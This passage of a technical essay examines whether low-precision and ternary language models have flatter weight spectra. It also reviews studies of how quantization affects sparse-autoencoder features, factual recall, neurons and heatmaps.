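
The excess may come from learned feature directions, but the share also rises if some rows of a matrix have larger weights than others. Shuffling the weights within each row and measuring the share again would help separate the two effects.

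### Do 16-bit models have concentrated spectra?

The baseline affects only the low end of the comparison. The comparison also depends on the 85% figure for 16-bit models, which is hard to reconcile with published spectra.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares the weight matrices of three language models with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a random matrix. The paper scales the law's curve to the variance of each matrix. One of the three models is Llama 3.1-8B, which is also among Divinci AI's 16-bit models. Its feed-forward matrices measure 4,096 by 14,336, so the curve starts at 0.47 times the matrix's root-mean-square singular value. If 64 directions held 85% of the variance, the other 4,032 would share 15%, and their root mean square would be only 0.39 times that of the whole matrix. Most of them would fall below the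 start of the curve. But in the layer the paper describes in most detail, the down-projection matrix, which produces the feed-forward block's output, has no such group of small values.

Measurements of attention matrices support the same conclusion. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), Dewage, Pensky and colleagues counted the singular values above the range expected of a random matrix in 11 models. The query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B had about 1,519 of them per layer, which held 87.8% of the variance. The variance was therefore concentrated, but that share took up more than a third of the 4,096 directions, whereas Divinci AI attributes the same share to 64.

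The value matrices of Qwen2.5-7B, which determine what an attention head passes on, were much flatter. On average, 73 directions per layer exceeded the random range and together held 25.7% of the variance. A random matrix of that shape would have about 21% in its top 64 directions. The Divinci post's reasoning would imply that these matrices have almost no structure, although they were not trained in low precision.

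Published spectra don't support a general rule that 64 directions account for 85% of the variance in a 16-bit model. However, neither paper gives a top-64 share for feed-forward matrices, which may differ from attention matrices.

### Were the measurements comparable?

Inconsistencies in Divinci AI's own material make the contrast still harder to interpret. The company first says that its figures describe the down-projection, but a later table labels the same figures for Gemma, BitNet and Bonsai as the gate projection, which is a different matrix. The two matrices are unlikely to have produced the same numbers in three different models.

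*Kimi-K2-Instruct Vindex* (Mooring, 2026), a description of the company's data on one model, lists Gemma's top-64 share as 0.041. If this were correct, 16-bit Gemma would have a flatter spectrum than BitNet. The number probably comes from a different measurement, because Divinci AI's *The Architecture Every Language Model Converges To* (2026) gives 0.041 as the variance of Gemma's activations.

Divinci AI also doesn't say how many singular values it counted when it calculated the shares for 16-bit models. If the singular values follow a power law and the first is 20 times the 200th, which is within the range the company reports for these models, the top 64 hold 86% of the variance of the first 200 directions but only 67% of the variance of all 4,096. Leaving out the smaller values could therefore explain the high figure.

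Accounts of how Bonsai was trained conflict. Divinci AI calls it natively trained in one place but says in another that its developers started from a higher-precision checkpoint. Mooring lists it as a 16-bit model that its developers rounded after training. If that listing is correct, Bonsai contradicts the same document's explanation that training precision, not storage precision, flattens the spectrum.

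We can also use Bonsai's origin to test the 85% figure. If the weights follow a bell curve, replacing each with its sign preserves about 64% of the variance along the original directions and turns the rest into rounding error, which spreads over many directions. A matrix with a top-64 share of 0.85 would therefore still have a share of about 0.54 after rounding to one bit. Further training would have had to change most of the matrix to reduce that share to 0.093. It is at least as likely that the starting checkpoint never had a share of 0.85.

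The three models added later don't isolate the effect of precision either. They are mixture-of-experts models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and they differ from the small 16-bit models in architecture, data and training method as well as in number format. Divinci AI had also earlier reported a concentrated spectrum in GPT-OSS-120B, which has 4-bit weights, and this conflicts with the broader claim that structure disappears at any precision below 16 bits.

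Mooring fairly calls the result "hypothesis-generating". The low-precision matrices may well have flatter spectra than some 16-bit matrices, but the size of the difference is uncertain, and the measurements don't show that low-precision training caused it.

### A flat spectrum can still contain features

Even if the contrast were real, it would be weak evidence about features. A permutation matrix, which only reorders coordinates, has singular values that all equal 1, so with 4,096 rows its top-64 share is 64/4,096, or about 1.6%. A random square matrix of that size has a share of about 6%. The permutation matrix has the flatter spectrum, yet it sends each input coordinate to exactly one output coordinate without mixing. If each coordinate carried one feature, the features would be perfectly localised and their pathways separate.

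The spectrum also weights every possible input direction equally, whereas real inputs use some directions far more than others. Staats and colleagues cite earlier work that found that transformers' activations often occupy relatively few dimensions even though their weight matrices do not. A layer with a flat weight spectrum can therefore act on a few meaningful directions in practice. Divinci AI itself says the structure may lie in the activations, or in a form that singular values can't capture.

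Learned weights can match the prediction for a random matrix exactly. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) gives the example of a student network that learns to imitate a teacher whose weights are random. If the student has the same architecture and learns perfectly, its weights also have the spectrum of a random matrix.

Singular directions that look like noise in a language model's weight spectrum can be essential for some tasks. Dewage and colleagues removed about 219 of the 1,024 directions in each layer's value matrix in LLaMA-3-8B, choosing at random among those within the range expected of a random matrix. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 66.0% to 25.4%, about what guessing would give.

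Large singular values matter too. When the team removed all the attention directions above the random range from Mistral-7B, the model's scores on three benchmarks fell close to chance. Staats and colleagues found learned information at both ends of the spectrum. In the feed-forward matrices of a Pythia model, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. A high top-64 share would therefore suggest that training had strengthened some directions, but a low share would not mean that the others hold no learned information.

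Divinci AI also found that small edits to weights, which can delete a fact from a 16-bit model, failed on Bonsai. This result is more relevant to the question of separable circuits because it involves an intervention. But the post gives few details, and rounding alone could explain the failure. In the ternary example, a latent weight had to move from 0.30 to 0.21 before its rounded value changed. If a developer edits a low-precision model and then rounds it again, small changes disappear however well organised the network is.

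### Overlap in ternary networks

A small informal experiment compared the feature directions of ordinary and ternary networks more directly, by repeating Elhage and colleagues' toy model with both kinds of weights. With 20 features and five dimensions, features began to overlap at somewhat higher sparsity in the ternary networks than in the ordinary ones. When each feature was on 3% of the time, the ternary network represented about as many features as the ordinary one with less overlap, and most of its overlaps were between pairs of features pointing in opposite directions.

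With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, both kinds of network represented a similar number of features per dimension at nearly every sparsity. They also arranged correlated features in similar ways. The experiment was too small to show that ternary weights reduce superposition, but it gave no sign that they destroy the geometry of features.

The preference for opposite pairs may come partly from the limited choice of directions. In two dimensions, ternary weights allow only eight directions, 45 degrees apart. They can't form the pentagon that ordinary networks sometimes form, because it needs angles of 72 degrees. They can always form opposite pairs, because reversing every sign in a ternary vector gives another ternary vector. The restriction probably matters much less in a real language model, because the number of possible directions grows quickly with dimension. There are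 242 in five dimensions, and at BitNet's width of 2,560 the number has more than 1,200 digits.

Ternary directions don't have to interfere more, either. Two random ternary vectors with m coordinates have a mean squared overlap of about 1/m, like two vectors of ordinary random numbers. Liu and colleagues' account of how interference falls with width could therefore apply to ternary networks too, although rounding the activations would add some error.

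There appears to be no published SAE or circuit study of a language model trained from the start with ternary or 1-bit weights. The matched models in *Sparse-BitNet* would be a good starting point because they differ in precision but share an architecture and training data. Researchers could compare the 3-billion-parameter ternary model with two 16-bit models, one of the same size and one with about 1.7 billion parameters and the same loss as the ternary model. If a ternary network is effectively a smaller 16-bit network, its features should resemble those of the 1.7-billion-parameter model more closely than those of the 3-billion-parameter 16-bit model.

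## What rounding does to the features of a trained model

Ternary networks can adapt to their coarse weights during training. More often, developers train a model in 16 bits and round its weights afterwards (post-training quantization). The original and rounded models have the same number of parameters, architecture and training history, so any difference between their features comes from the rounding.

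### Four weights at 8 and 4 bits

Round-to-nearest, the simplest method, is absmax quantization applied to weights, so the largest absolute weight sets the step size. With b bits, there are 2^(b−1) − 1 steps on each side of zero, or 127 for 8 bits and 7 for 4 bits.

Suppose a neuron has four incoming weights, the largest of which is 0.70. The steps are then about 0.0055 at 8 bits and 0.1 at 4 bits:

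| Original weight | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.7 |
| 0.33 | 0.331 | 0.3 |
| −0.12 | −0.121 | −0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0 |

If all four inputs are 1, the neuron receives 0.95 with the original weights, 0.948 at 8 bits and 0.90 at 4 bits. If only the fourth input is active, it receives nothing at 4 bits. A single very large weight would make the rounding steps coarser for the other three, as outliers do when activations are rounded.

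### Reading both models with one SAE

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, June 2026) tested how many features survive this kind of rounding in Pythia-70M and in Gemma-2-2B, which is about 30 times larger. For each model, Duan took a published SAE trained by other researchers on the original model's hidden states at one layer. Duan ran the same tokens through the original and rounded models and used the same frozen SAE to convert both sets of hidden states into feature activations.

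Duan then computed the correlation between each feature's activations in the two models. A feature survived if the correlation was above 0.9. It was degraded if the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was lower. If rounding simply adds independent noise to a feature, the correlation falls to 0.9 when the noise is about half as large as the feature's own variation. The results cover the features that were active on more than one token in a thousand, 5,688 in Pythia and 7,144 in Gemma:

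| Bits | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Pythia: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

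Most features that fail at 5 bits or more are blurred (degraded) rather than destroyed (damaged). At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's features were degraded but none were damaged. Damaged features outnumbered degraded ones only in Gemma at 4 bits.

Rounding to 7 bits improved Gemma's perplexity even though it degraded 18.7% of the active features. Perplexity improved in all five random text samples that Duan tried. With more context, rounding to 6 bits also improved perplexity, by 3.5%, although only half the features survived.

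The improvement is reproducible, but the unrounded Gemma did unusually badly on this test, with a perplexity of 458.5, and still 46.4 with more context. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports 17.7 for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on the same text collection, and also an anomalously high 410 for Gemma. The two models split text into tokens differently, so their perplexities are hard to compare, but such a large gap suggests that something in the test setup disrupted Gemma. Rounding may have improved Gemma's perplexity by partly counteracting that disruption. Duan measured the features in the same setup, so Gemma's survival rates could be affected as well.

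Pythia did not have this problem. At 7 bits, its perplexity rose by only 2.3% while 13.7% of its features degraded, which is better evidence that a small change in perplexity can accompany a larger change in the features.

### Strong features survive

A feature's peak activation in the original model was the best single predictor of whether the feature survived. At 6 bits, 5% of Gemma's features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. The figures for Pythia were 13% and 96%.

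Duan attributes the pattern to the size of the rounding noise relative to each feature's signal. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a feature with a standard deviation of 2 keeps a correlation of 0.97 with its original values, while one with a standard deviation of 0.5 falls to 0.71. Part of the pattern may also come from Gemma's SAE, which sets any activation below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 1, a feature that drops from 1.1 to 0.9 disappears from the readout, although it has hardly changed in the hidden state.

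Duan also compared rounding with magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. Pruning 17.5% of Pythia's weights and 16.25% of Gemma's gave about the same perplexity as 6-bit rounding. Of the features that failed under at least one method, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma failed under both. If the two methods affected features independently, the overlap would be about 24% for Pythia and 37% for Gemma. Pruning damaged more of Gemma's features, and only 38.6% survived.

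Rare features survived rounding at least as well as common ones. Borobia and colleagues had already reported this for pruning. When they removed 30% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth.

Their method has a weakness, however. They trained separate SAEs on the original and pruned models and matched features by direction. By this criterion, two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features, yet 50–80% of features matched between the original and a lightly pruned model. The comparisons between original and pruned models seem to have used the same seed for both SAEs, so the shared starting weights could explain much of that agreement, especially for rare features, whose directions training updates less often. Duan avoided this problem by using a frozen SAE and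 also found that frequent features failed more often, so that pattern is probably real.

How well a feature survives pruning does not indicate how important it is. Borobia and colleagues deleted, one at a time, the 100 features that had survived pruning best and the 100 that had survived worst, and found that the two groups affected the model's output equally.

### Can a frozen SAE misread the rounded model?

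Suppose two independent, equally strong features lie along the axes of a plane, and rounding rotates both by 30 degrees. A fixed readout of one feature then picks up some of the other, so its correlation with the original falls to 0.87 and the feature counts as degraded. A readout rotated by the same 30 degrees would recover both features exactly. But nobody retrains the network's later layers after rounding, so they might mix the two features just as the SAE does.

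Two other experiments suggest that the original SAE still works fairly well on a compressed model. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half the weights in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. The original SAEs reconstructed the pruned models' activations nearly as well as new SAEs trained on those models. A forum post, *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, tested rounding instead. Rounding to 4 bits raised the share of variance that the original SAE failed to reconstruct only from 0.35% to 0.38% in Gemma 3 4B and from 0.42% to 0.44% in Gemma 3 12B.

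A large rotation would probably have made reconstruction worse, so these results count somewhat against that explanation. They don't contradict Duan's, because reconstruction error compares the SAE's output with the compressed model's own activations, not the original model's. If rounding shrinks a feature's activation from 5 to 3, an SAE that outputs 3 reconstructs the hidden state perfectly even though the feature has changed.

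The survival rates also depend on the threshold and layer Duan chose. When Pythia was rounded to 6 bits, 80.1% of features survived at a threshold of 0.80, but only 44.4% at 0.95. The 6-bit survival rate also fell from 99.95% at layer 2 to 62.4% at layer 4, probably because errors build up from layer to layer.

Duan's plain rounding is also cruder than the methods developers normally use at 4 bits. The choice of method made a large difference in pruning. When Borobia and colleagues removed 30% of the weights in Gemma 2 2B, 21% of features survived magnitude pruning but 79% survived Wanda, which selects weights by the strength of their inputs as well as their size. A better rounding method might preserve many more features than Duan's did.

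### Facts, neurons and circuits after rounding

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined GPTQ, a widely used method that chooses rounded weights to keep each layer's output close to the original. With its weights rounded to 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 27% of the facts, such as a country's capital, that it had recalled at full precision. Three other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters failed on about 12%.

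The 4-bit models worked in much the same way as the originals, even for the lost facts. They depended on the same token positions and layers, and the 50 main directions of their activations stayed more than 80% similar. Keeping just the first two layers of Llama at 8 bits restored 68% of the lost facts.

At 2 bits, the computation broke down. More than 30% of the gates that switch feed-forward neurons on or off changed sign, and the set of most active neurons mostly changed. Rounding only the first two layers to 2 bits cut recall from 100% to 42%, even on facts that the 4-bit model still recalled.

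Duan found that few features survived at 4 bits, but the two results are compatible. The 50 main directions account for over 90% of the variance, so thousands of weaker features could degrade without changing that comparison much. GPTQ should also do less damage than plain rounding.

Rounding to 4 or 8 bits had modest effects on neurons. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) scored neurons by how much they raised the probability of the correct fact. After rounding, fewer neurons had high scores, especially in the last layers. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) found that the number of neurons that are almost never active hardly changed.

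There is less evidence about circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested whether knowing a circuit helps decide which components to keep at higher precision when most weights have 3 bits. In the only two models tested, choosing components this way was neither significantly worse nor clearly better than spreading the precision evenly.

### Image classifiers that look at different regions

In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (July 2026), Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman rounded five image classifiers to 8 and 4 bits and compared heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which calculates them from gradients in a late layer, and with LIME, which alters parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

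Accuracy fell only slightly, but the heatmaps of some networks changed a great deal. These are the average correlations between LIME heatmaps before and after rounding:

| Network | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Grad-CAM heatmaps changed less. For EfficientNet-B0, their correlation with the originals was 0.67 at 8 bits and 0.59 at 4 bits.

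The new heatmaps were still reasonably faithful to the rounded networks. Hiding the regions marked as important lowered the networks' confidence about as much as it had before rounding. This suggests that several sets of regions can support the same prediction, and that rounding can change which ones a heatmap highlights.

LIME chooses its alterations at random, so some of the disagreement could come from the method. Comparing two LIME runs on the same unrounded network would show how much. The experiment also tested no transformers, and it used only two small tasks: telling pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles. Heatmaps show which parts of an image matter, so a feature could change without any change in the heatmap.

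### Do larger models keep more of their features?

Nobody seems to have measured feature survival in models of several sizes from one family. In Duan's experiments, the larger model kept fewer features at 7 bits and below, but Pythia and Gemma also differ in architecture, training data, SAE and the layer tested. Survival was 62% in one layer of the small model and nearly 100% in another, so the gap between the two models is almost no evidence about the effect of size. The forum post on Gemma 3 compared two sizes from one family, but it measured reconstruction, which barely changed in either.

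The neuron counts don't show a consistent trend either. Singh and Sajjad counted the neurons that contributed most to predictions in three layers of each model. After 4-bit rounding, the number rose in two models with about 3 billion parameters and in Llama-2-7B, but fell in two other models with 7 billion parameters.

Better evidence supports the claim that larger models keep more of their abilities after rounding. Wang and colleagues found that rounding harmed factual recall more in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 than in the 14-billion-parameter one. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters on 429 rare English words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, every model below 2 billion parameters lost 20–67% of its correct definitions, while most models above 3 billion lost far fewer. The larger model lost less in five of the six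 families where models could be compared.

After rounding, the small models could often still use words they could no longer define. But one with about a billion parameters wrote of taking "a dirge through Europe", although before rounding it had correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song.

Small models usually lost more of the rarer words on the list, but Duan found that rare features were not especially fragile. Both can be true, because a definition depends on many features. If a definition needs ten features and each has a 90% chance of surviving, all ten survive only 35% of the time. The model may also have stored rare words more weakly before rounding.

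A larger model may keep more of its abilities after rounding because it stores the same information in more places, so errors in one place matter less. Deleting a French neuron did far less harm to the largest Pythia model than to the smallest, which fits this explanation. Withstanding rounding better therefore doesn't imply that a larger model's features are better separated, and if redundancy is the reason, they are less localised.
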